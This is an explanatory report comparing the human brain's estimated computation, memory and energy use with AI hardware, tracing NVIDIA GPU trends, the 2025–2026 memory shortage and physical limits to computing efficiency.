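Much of the spread in these estimates comes from not knowing how much biological detail matters. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a model of the fruit fly's brain by Shiu and colleagues, with over 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron only adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires at a threshold. The researchers took the connections from a wiring map and fitted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. The model still got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. This is some evidence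 for the low estimates, though most of the tests were about feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood well.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its wiring map dates from 1986. An ordinary computer has more than enough power and memory to simulate it, but researchers still can't reproduce its full range of behavior. They lack data on how its neurons work, which a faster computer wouldn't provide.

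In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in China. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' peak. Spikes travel between processors in messages averaging 357 bytes, too small to use the network well. The synapses take up so much memory that the program recalculates them as needed instead of storing them all. For mammalian brains generally, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* names memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power.

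### Memory

Most of the brain's memory is probably stored in the strengths of its synapses. The studies that Carlsmith reviews put the information in one synapse at between a quarter of a bit and about 5 bits. Moravec assumed one byte, which for 100 trillion synapses comes to 100 terabytes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 1,000 terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking emulation needs 8,000 terabytes, because it has ten times as many synapses as Moravec assumed and uses 8 bytes for each, half of them to record what the synapse connects to.

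Estimates of how much a person has learned are much smaller. Bostrom cites one of about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), guessed that the total is at most about 10 gigabytes, which is what a person would store at 100 bits per second for 25 years. Byrnes raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books nearly word for word.

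These figures can all be roughly right, because synapses compute as well as store information. Byrnes suggests that if one piece of knowledge is used in a thousand different calculations, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it. Each small patch of the visual cortex also has to learn to detect edges separately, while an image-recognition network can apply one set of weights to the whole picture. A computer might be able to avoid much of this duplication.

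*Hostages* (2026) compares the number of synapses in the brain with the number of weights in the largest artificial networks, which it puts at 10^11 to 10^12. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is already above that range, but the brain still has 36 to 360 times as many synapses as the model has weights.

Comparing a person's working memory of four or five chunks with a model's context window of a million tokens is also misleading, because chunks and tokens are different things. A chunk can be a whole chess opening or a friend's face, since it refers to something already in long-term memory. A model with fixed weights also has to keep whatever it learns during a conversation in its context window or in outside notes, while people move the morning's events into longer-term memory and need a cue to recall some of them. In Byrnes's example, Bob sees no resemblance between a painting and an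 old drawing of himself until Alice mentions the drawing. The fairest human counterpart to a context window is probably working memory, recent memories and a notebook combined, although the window has the advantage of holding the exact words.

### Energy

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts the power draw of one Rubin chip at roughly 1.8 kilowatts, as much as 90 human brains use. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of these chips into a 100-megawatt data center, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip including the data center's other power use. At that rate, a rack of 72 chips uses about 180 kilowatts, as much as 9,000 brains.

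Whether the brain also does more computation per joule depends on how many operations per second it is estimated to perform. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, and at that precision a Rubin chip performs about 10^13 operations per joule at its peak. If the brain does 10^15 operations per second, it performs five times as many per joule as the chip. If it does 10^17, it is about 500 times as efficient as the chip, and if it does only 10^13, the chip is about 20 times as efficient. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) estimates that the brain is 51,000 times as efficient as NVIDIA's A100 chip from 2020, mostly because it puts the brain at 10^18 operations per second.

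### A PC, a chip and a rack beside the brain

The PC in the next table is the high-end gaming model that Byrnes used as a benchmark in early 2023, so a current one should do somewhat better. Its speed is for 32-bit numbers and would be higher at 8 bits, the precision used for the Rubin figures. The brain's bandwidth is what a computer would need if it had to read one byte for every spike through a synapse.

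| | Operations per second | Fast memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 10^13 to 10^17 | 100 GB of learned information, or 100 TB at a byte per synapse | 10 to 1,000 TB/s |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 4090 | 8.3 × 10^13 | 24 GB | 1 TB/s |
| One Rubin chip | 1.75 × 10^16 | 288 GB | 19 TB/s |
| Rack of 72 Rubin chips | 1.26 × 10^18 | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s |

One Rubin chip can perform about 17 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, and the rack exceeds the top of the range of estimates for the brain. Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic speed. If the machine needs a byte for every synapse, one chip has only about 1/350 of the memory required, and the rack reaches 75 terabytes only by including the slower memory attached to its ordinary processors. If the machine needs only 100 gigabytes of learned information, one chip has nearly three times the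 memory required.

The rack has over 1,000 times the arithmetic speed of a 10^15 FLOP/s brain but only 1.4 to 140 times the bandwidth, so a program that worked like a brain would run out of bandwidth long before it reached 1,000 times human speed.

### How much hardware human-level AI needs

Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that the gaming PC could run an AI as good and as fast at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate assumes that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient.

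Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes. He prefers the lower figures for synapses and firing rates and allows one FLOP per spike, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He then argues that even this is too high, because simulating a machine takes far more computation than doing the machine's job directly. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's perfect emulator needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast, but 25-megahertz PCs had played the same games well enough in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that an AI using the brain's methods without simulating its neurons could need only a hundredth of the computation, though he admits he has no justification for the number.

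Memory is the weak point. Byrnes originally reasoned that the PC could read through 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times per second, which seemed like plenty. At his corrected limit of 100 gigabytes, the PC could read through it all only ten times per second, and the knowledge would no longer fit on the graphics card. He kept his 75% estimate, which may still be right if most people's knowledge is well below the limit or if a program rarely needs most of it.

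The AI researcher Jacob Cannell objected that a GPU performs about 1,000 operations for every byte it fetches, while in the brain the ratio is close to one because each synapse both stores and computes. For the Rubin chip, the ratio is still about 900. Cannell also suspected that compressing the brain's knowledge into so little space would greatly increase the computation needed to use it. Byrnes replied that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, stored its knowledge compactly and still seemed to do more thinking per FLOP than the brain. This comparison treats one pass through GPT-3 as roughly one human thought, so it is weak evidence.

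Others think the brain is close to the physical limit of efficiency. Anthony Aguirre wrote on the forecasting site Metaculus that he would be surprised if biology had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit. The site's median forecast for human-level AI was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, over 3,000 times what the gaming PC can do. Byrnes answered that an axon uses energy along its whole length to move a signal, which isn't computation. One study in Carlsmith's review found that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum, which makes Aguirre's view hard to defend.

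A better objection is that the usual counts leave out most of what happens inside a neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to imitate a single detailed neuron, and scaling up from the size of that network gives an estimate of about 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. That would take about 800 Rubin racks, so no single computer would be enough. Carlsmith replies that activity inside a cell matters to the rest of the brain only if it changes the signals the cell sends, and that the brain's other signals are mostly slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. The estimate may also be too high because a smaller network might imitate the neuron equally well.

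Carlsmith noticed that experts often disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want evidence before they add anything, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before they leave anything out. The fruit fly results support the first group, but they may not extend to the human brain, which can do scientific work that a fly's brain can't.

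The brain may also be a poor guide because it did not evolve for the work we most want from AI. Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, observes that playing chess far better than any human takes a much smaller "brain" than an insect's. By Byrnes's rough figures, a superhuman chess program needs fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thinks a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably far outperform people at both. If so, we have had the hardware for such a mind for years but lack the design.

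## The record of processor speed, memory, price and energy use

### Why clock rates stopped rising

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at 740,000 clock cycles per second. By late 2004, Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion. The clock rate had doubled about every 2.7 years for 33 years, and old programs ran faster on each new machine without anyone rewriting them. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 billion cycles per second, and only in short bursts, though it would have passed 600 billion if the earlier rate of doubling had continued.

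Moore's law didn't cause the stall, since transistors kept getting smaller and more numerous. What ended was Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, who in 1974 described how to shrink transistors without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly

P = C V² f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by 30% and lower the voltage by 30% too. C falls to 0.7 of its old value and V² to 0.49, while the smaller transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Power per transistor therefore halves. So does the transistor's area, which means that a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs them 1.4 times as fast and gives off no more heat.

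This works only while the voltage keeps falling. By the mid-2000s it was close to one volt, and below that, transistors leak too much current when switched off. If the voltage stays the same, the next 30% shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat per square millimeter. Chipmakers therefore stopped raising the clock rate and used the extra transistors for more processor cores, and later for circuits specialized for particular kinds of arithmetic. Single cores still improved by doing more per clock tick, but the gains came much more slowly than before.

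AI chips are an extreme case of hardware getting faster almost entirely by doing more operations at once. NVIDIA's first data-center GPU, the Tesla C870 of 2007, ran its arithmetic circuits at 1.35 billion ticks per second. The H100 of 2022 runs at up to 1.98 billion, less than 1.5 times as fast, yet its peak 16-bit throughput is almost 3,000 times as high.

### NVIDIA's data-center chips since 2007

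The most thorough measurement of this progress comes from a group at MIT. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 GPUs, from the C870 to the B300 of 2025. For each measure they fitted an exponential curve,

Y = α e^(βt)

where t is the year. This amounts to drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the data, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. They did this once for all 102 chips and once for the best chip of each year.

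The next table gives their doubling times and what these rates would add up to over ten years.

| Measure | Doubling time, all chips | Ten-year growth, all chips | Ten-year growth, best chip of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.43 years | 127× | 187× |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 1.67 years | 63× | 96× |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 2.05 to 3.79 years | 6× to 29× | 32× |
| Memory capacity | 3.29 years | 8.2× | 14× |
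| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 7.7× | 13× |
| Price at launch | 5.03 years | 4.0× | 7.7× |
| Power | about 15 years | 1.6× | 2.3× |

The range for 64-bit arithmetic comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues fitting NVIDIA chips with many 64-bit circuits separately from those with only a few.

The power figure for all chips is a little misleading. Sixty of the 102 draw between 200 and 300 watts, because about 300 watts is the most a standard expansion card can receive. The best chips now exceed this limit by using special power supplies and cooling, and their power draw rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. In the 1990s, ordinary processors became faster without comparable increases in price and power. Today a B300 draws two to three times as much power as a top server processor and costs almost five times as much.

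All the performance figures are theoretical peaks. NVIDIA calculates them at the boost clock, which a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. Prices are the weakest part of the data, because large customers negotiate their own deals and NVIDIA rarely publishes a list price. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to exclude about a third of the chips from their per-dollar analysis.

### The memory wall

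The first and fifth rows of the table together show the memory wall. In ten years, arithmetic speed grows 127-fold and memory bandwidth 7.7-fold, so the number of operations a chip can perform for each byte it fetches grows about 17-fold. A program that kept both the arithmetic circuits and the memory of an old chip fully busy would run 7.7 times as fast on a chip ten years newer, but would leave about 94% of the new chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

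The gap would be even wider without high-bandwidth memory, which has a very wide connection to the processor. When NVIDIA adopted it in 2016, the highest bandwidth in its data-center line rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second in one generation. But capacity halved at first, from 32 to 16 gigabytes, and took years to catch up.

Capacity and bandwidth have since grown at similar rates, so the time a chip takes to read its whole memory once has changed little, from 22 milliseconds on the 2016 chip, the P100, to 15 on Rubin, NVIDIA's newest. A program that fills the memory and has to read all of it at every step can therefore use much more memory than it could ten years ago, but each step takes only about a third less time.

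The memory wall also depends on how designers use their transistors. On the chips with few 64-bit circuits, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth grew at the same rate. The gap between the two is widest for the short number formats that AI uses, where NVIDIA has added the most arithmetic capacity.

The gap between growth in arithmetic and growth in bandwidth is about the same when measured per dollar. Across the chips with known prices, 16-bit arithmetic per dollar rose by about 41% a year, or roughly 30-fold in ten years, while bandwidth per dollar rose by only 8% a year, or about twofold.

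### Why other estimates are slower or faster

Rahman (2024), in the research institute Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, much slower than the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Over ten years, that is 22-fold growth instead of 127-fold.

One reason is the choice of chips. Epoch AI includes accelerators from any maker if someone used them to train a notable model or a large cloud company rents them out for AI work. Its dataset had over 170 chips in 2024 and now has over 180. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives rarely used chips as much weight as the ones that do most of the world's AI work.

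How the sources treat tensor cores probably matters more. These circuits, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, only multiply small grids of numbers and add up the results, which is most of what a neural network needs. Epoch AI tracks them separately from a chip's general-purpose circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine both in a single series, always using the faster one, arguing that the two compete for the same space on the chip.

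The single series is the right one for the owner of a machine that runs neural networks, because the owner did get the jump in performance. But it is a poor basis for extrapolation. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' account, the introduction of 16-bit circuits and then tensor cores raised performance roughly tenfold, and that gain can't be repeated. Growth of 62% a year over the 18 years of their data comes to about 6,000-fold. Removing one tenfold jump leaves about 600-fold, or 43% a year, which is most of the way down to Epoch AI's figure. This calculation is rough because a fitted trend doesn't depend only on its endpoints.

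Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is at the other extreme. At a trade show in 2024, NVIDIA presented a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or 138% a year, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the Blackwell B200. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparse data, in which at least two of every four numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. The shorter numbers account for a factor of about four and the skipping for another two. That leaves about 130-fold, or 84% a year, which still includes the one-time gain from tensor cores.

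### Shorter numbers

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the rate of arithmetic. Shorter numbers also use less memory and bandwidth. NVIDIA's 4-bit format compensates for having so few values by storing a scale factor for every block of 16 numbers, so the same 16 values can represent tiny numbers in one block and large ones in another.

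How much accuracy a model loses depends on which numbers the programmer shortens. Patel and Singh describe methods that compress a model's weights to three or four bits with very little loss. The intermediate results that a model computes as it runs are harder to compress. In models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few of these results are around 100 times as large as the rest, and simply rounding everything to 8 bits makes the model much worse. To avoid this, programmers handle the outliers separately or rescale the numbers before rounding.

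Language models do gain from lower precision, even if a 4-bit operation is less useful than a 16-bit one. But this gain can't continue for long, because going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit.

NVIDIA has shifted its designs toward the shortest number formats. Halving the length of numbers twice, from 16 bits to 4, should make arithmetic four times as fast, but on Rubin it is almost nine times as fast. Wccftech lists an even higher 4-bit rate of 50 quadrillion operations per second for running models, compared with 35 quadrillion for training them. Jon Peddie Research says the 50 quadrillion figure is for sparse data. The shift has hurt users who need 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit performance of NVIDIA's best chips peaked in 2022 and then fell, and by 2025 AMD's top chip was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's on 64-bit numbers.

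### Price

For a buyer with a fixed budget, performance per dollar matters more than the performance of the best chip. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023 (plausible range 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The calculation covers 24 chips, weights each by how much buyers spent on it, and corrects for inflation. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits per operation, so a switch to shorter numbers doesn't count as progress by itself.

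Performance per dollar improved unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and its close relative the H200, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over nine years, which also works out to 49% a year.

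A chip's price depends on the seller's profit margin as well as on engineering. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, by Epoch AI's figures, but Google pays what the chip costs to produce, while NVIDIA's customers also pay its profit margin. If competition cut that margin, performance per dollar would jump without any change in the chips.

In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) find a similar long-run trend. They fitted price trends for computing and storage to work out when it becomes cheaper to regenerate an AI image than to keep it on disk. The price of 16-bit arithmetic fell by about 30% a year, so a dollar bought about 43% more of it each year. The price of arithmetic in the shortest number format each chip supports fell by about 41% a year.

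Even so, better chips account for only a small part of the recent growth in AI computing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Individual chips have improved much more slowly, so developers got most of the increase by using more chips and running them for longer.

### Energy

Zheng and colleagues also calculated energy per operation by dividing each chip's rated power by its peak arithmetic rate. A trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on the P100 in 2016, 1.28 joules on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 joules on the B200 in 2024. On the fitted trend, energy per operation fell by about 31% a year, or 42% a year with each chip's shortest number format. The 31% fall is equivalent to 45% more operations per joule each year, close to the 40% that Rahman (2024) found for 16-bit arithmetic in *Leading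 ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*.

The three data points suggest that the trend is slowing. Energy per operation fell 11-fold between 2016 and 2020, as tensor cores arrived, but only about threefold between 2020 and 2024. Rubin draws about 1.8 kilowatts and performs 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, so it uses 0.45 joules per trillion operations, no better than the B200. Its 4-bit arithmetic did improve, to 0.05 joules per trillion operations from 0.08 on the B300.

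NVIDIA's own figure is much larger. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than ten times the throughput per watt of the previous generation on AI agents. MLPerf is a set of standard speed tests for AI hardware. The tenfold gain isn't comparable with a 31% yearly trend in energy per operation, because it is for a complete system on one type of work, where the memory, the links between chips and the software can matter more than the arithmetic circuits. The figure could be accurate, and a user running agents would get the full benefit, but a different program would see a smaller gain.

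### Disks and tape

Storage has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. According to Zheng and colleagues, the price of consumer hard disks fell from $46 per terabyte in 2010 to $14.40 in 2022, or about 9% a year. Tape is cheaper, but its price has nearly stopped falling. It fell from $46.90 per terabyte in 2013 to $11.30 in 2021, and then only to $10.40 in 2025, even though the newest cartridges hold much more. The power needed to keep a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) on disk fell by about 20% a year until 2016, when manufacturers began filling large drives with helium to reduce drag. After an initial drop with the switch to helium, it has fallen by only about 7% a year.

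For a single machine, though, disk capacity is already cheap. Storing one byte for each synapse in a human brain would take 100 terabytes, which would fit on four large drives and cost $2,000 at Zheng and colleagues' 2025 price of $20 per terabyte. But reading each drive in full takes more than a day. The market research firm TrendForce expects the latest high-bandwidth memory to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At that price, holding the same data in memory would cost $2.4 million to $4.4 million.

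### The memory shortage

That price partly reflects a shortage that began in 2025. High-bandwidth memory is a premium form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and manufacturers make it on the same production lines as ordinary DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron moved capacity to high-bandwidth memory for AI data centers, which left less memory for other buyers (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026). Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported in November that Samsung had raised some prices by as much as 60% since September. The head of Silicon Motion, which makes controller chips for storage, said there had never before been severe shortages of hard disks, DRAM, high-bandwidth memory and flash all at once. By late December, prices for some kinds of memory had more than doubled since February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

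In 2026 prices rose much faster. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 93% to 98% in the first quarter, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), which forecast another 58% to 63% for the second. AI companies had begun buying large numbers of ordinary servers to run their models' agents, and these servers need conventional memory. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce estimated a rise of 13% to 18% for the third quarter and forecast 10% to 15% for the fourth.

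Multiplied together, these figures imply that conventional DRAM will cost about four times as much at the end of 2026 as at the start. Sales figures point to a similar increase. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter while shipments rose only about 4%, so revenue per unit shipped rose about 4.5-fold.

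Surprisingly, according to TrendForce, contract prices for high-bandwidth memory were falling in early 2026, which held back SK Hynix, the largest supplier.

New supply will take time because building a memory factory and bringing it to full production often takes three to five years, according to Deloitte. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expect the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency, which expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. TrendForce forecasts that prices will still be rising in 2027, though by 5% or less per quarter in the second half.

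Estimates of how much the big cloud companies spend on memory vary widely. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts memory and flash storage at 47% of their capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Deloitte expects memory to take roughly 30% of their data-center investment in 2026. By either estimate, memory has become one of the main costs of an AI system.

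Some computers have gotten worse. Evertiq reports that PC makers are fitting smaller solid-state drives in mainstream models to keep costs down. In the data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, GPU memory capacity per dollar grew by about 9% a year. At that rate, it would take about 16 years to make up for a fourfold price rise. Memory prices have usually fallen after past shortages, once new factories opened, so the loss probably won't last that long. Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025, before most of the price increase.

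### The leading chips in late 2026

NVIDIA's top chip is Rubin, which brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, about a sixth of the company's revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The table compares Rubin with the B300, NVIDIA's best chip of 2025. Arithmetic rates are in quadrillions of operations per second and exclude the speedup from sparsity.

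| | B300 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 2.25 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4.5 | 17.5 | 3.9 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 14 | 35 | 2.5 |
| Memory capacity | 270 GB | 288 GB | 1.1 |
| Memory bandwidth | about 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Power | 1.1 kW | about 1.8 kW | 1.6 |

Memory bandwidth grew faster than 16-bit arithmetic and about as fast as 4-bit arithmetic, so by those two measures the memory wall did not worsen in this generation. (Wccftech lists Rubin's bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, but NVIDIA specifies 19.2.) Memory capacity barely changed. NVIDIA (2026) reports up to twice the performance of the B300's generation in measured training tests, which is close to the gain in 16-bit arithmetic.

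There is no longer a single best chip for every purpose. AMD's MI455X carries 432 gigabytes of memory, 50% more than NVIDIA's Rubin. Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*, reports that the chip generated 21,333 tokens per second with the DeepSeek-R1 model in an offline MLPerf test, up to 30% more than NVIDIA's published result. AMD made this comparison itself. Offline tests also measure total throughput across many requests, which is a poor guide to how quickly any one user gets an answer. Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, reports that Google kept pace with NVIDIA in the November training tests.

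Not everyone can buy the newest chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that even after the United States agreed in December 2025 to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved customers abroad, the best exportable NVIDIA chip had less than a third of the B300's processing performance.

### How far past trends can be extended

The gains in speed came from both more transistors and more arithmetic per transistor. The P100 had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016, and Rubin, ten years later, has 336 billion, or 22 times as many. Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic is about 210 times as fast. Arithmetic per transistor has therefore risen nearly tenfold, mainly because designers have given a much larger share of the chip to tensor cores. That share can't keep growing indefinitely, which limits how far the trend can be extended.

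Miniaturization explains only part of the growth in transistors per chip. Rubin consists of two pieces of silicon, each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print, with a fast link between them. Del Sozzo and colleagues count such a pair as one chip. Joining more pieces would keep the trend going for a while, but this is closer to adding computers than to improving one, and the power and price of each "chip" would rise accordingly. How much further engineers can improve the silicon itself depends on physics and can't be determined by fitting a curve to past chips.

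A trend like this has broken before. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that 16-bit performance on NVIDIA's best chips has grown almost as fast as Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s. A forecast made in 2000 by fitting a curve to Intel's processors would have had decades of steady growth behind it, yet been badly wrong within about five years. Progress continued after Dennard scaling ended, but through parallel hardware. Programs that could use many circuits at once became thousands of times faster, while strictly serial programs gained little.

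## Calculations of how much further hardware can improve

The laws of physics limit what any computer can do, but today's chips are far from those limits. The current type of transistor has a much lower limit, and the improvements chipmakers plan for the next few years would still fall well short of it.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer can give off when it erases one bit of information:

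E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, or 27 °C, E is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The information about its earlier state can't be destroyed, so it ends up in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat. Erasing a bit therefore takes a minimum amount of energy. Flipping a bit has no such minimum, because a second flip restores the original, but ordinary chips lose information all the time. At 180 kilowatts, roughly the power of a rack of 72 Rubin chips, a computer at room temperature could erase at most 6 × 10^25 bits per second.

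Real switches need more than the minimum. A transistor holds its bit behind an energy barrier, and random heat would carry the bit over a barrier of kT ln 2 about half the time. In the simplest model, a barrier n times as high fails with probability 2^-n. Ten times the minimum gives one failure in about 1,000 tries, and a hundred times gives one in 10^30. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, expect reliable transistors to need 10 to 100 times the minimum. (CMOS is the standard transistor technology.)

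### A one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked how powerful a computer could be if it weighed one kilogram and filled one liter. Quantum mechanics limits its speed. A system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10^-34 joule seconds, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass (E = mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules), it would reach 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

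The total speed is the same for serial and parallel machines, because spreading the energy over twice as many circuits makes each of them half as fast.

Lloyd's limit on memory is about 2 × 10^31 bits. He calculates it from entropy, which measures how many different states the matter can be in. To use all of that memory, the computer would have to turn its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion produced an error, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun.

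He also considered ordinary matter, a kilogram of which contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and changed it 10^15 times per second, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second. That is over 10^20 times what a Rubin chip does, even counting each 4-bit operation as a thousand logical steps. But if every operation erased a bit, the machine would give off 3 × 10^19 watts at room temperature, more than 150 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it would have to compute almost entirely without erasing bits.

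Lloyd stresses that engineers may never reach these limits. His calculation rules out very little that anyone would want to build, and it gives no design for a machine even a thousand times better than today's.

### Size and heat

The speed of light becomes a limit much sooner. Ho and colleagues point out that light travels only 16 centimeters in one clock tick of NVIDIA's H100. A circuit that needs a reply within the same tick has to get it from less than 8 centimeters away, because the signal must go both ways and travels slower than light in real wires. A large machine can still do an enormous amount of work per second, but its distant parts can't take part in every step.

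Lloyd's one-liter computer has the same problem, but more severely. A message takes about 10^10 times as long to cross it as a bit takes to flip, so nearly all of its work has to be local. Compressing the same kilogram makes the computer more serial, but the two times become comparable only when it is a black hole 3 × 10^-27 meters across.

Stacking circuits in three dimensions shortens the distances between them, but it makes heat harder to remove. If a solid block of circuits doubles in every dimension, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface area to release it. If most of Rubin's 1.8 kilowatts goes into its two main pieces of silicon, these flat chips already give off about 100 watts per square centimeter, roughly ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate.

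Liquid cooling can handle this. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), Rubin systems can run on coolant as warm as 45 °C, so a data center designed for them can do without chillers. A thick stack of such chips would need cooling channels inside it, which would take up some of the space that stacking saves.

### The ceiling for present transistors

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient ordinary digital chips can become. They add up two costs, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

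energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation. The calculation assumes one wire per switch, with average length L and capacitance C per unit of length, charged to voltage V. Leakage from idle transistors was small enough to ignore.

A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs at least 300 transistors. About a tenth of the transistors on a typical chip switch in each clock cycle, so the lowest value for N is 30. The highest is 3,000, which allows for control circuits and other overhead. The other ranges are in the table.

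| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Chips in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch (Q) | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J | 10^-16 J or more |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | about 240 nm |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | about 0.7 V |

Wire capacitance is particularly hard to reduce. Ho and colleagues found that industry reports had listed it as about 2 picofarads per centimeter since 2007. Making a wire thinner lowers its capacitance a little but raises its resistance more, so signals slow down.

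They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The middle estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They divided this by 16 to compare it with the H100's 16-bit arithmetic, because the size of a multiplier circuit grows with the square of the number of bits. That left room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

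Rubin came out four years after the H100. The next table applies the same conversion to both chips, using their rated power and peak arithmetic speed.

| Number length | H100, operations per joule | Rubin, operations per joule | Estimated ceiling | Improvement left after Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 130-fold |
| 8 bits | 2.8 × 10^12 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120-fold |
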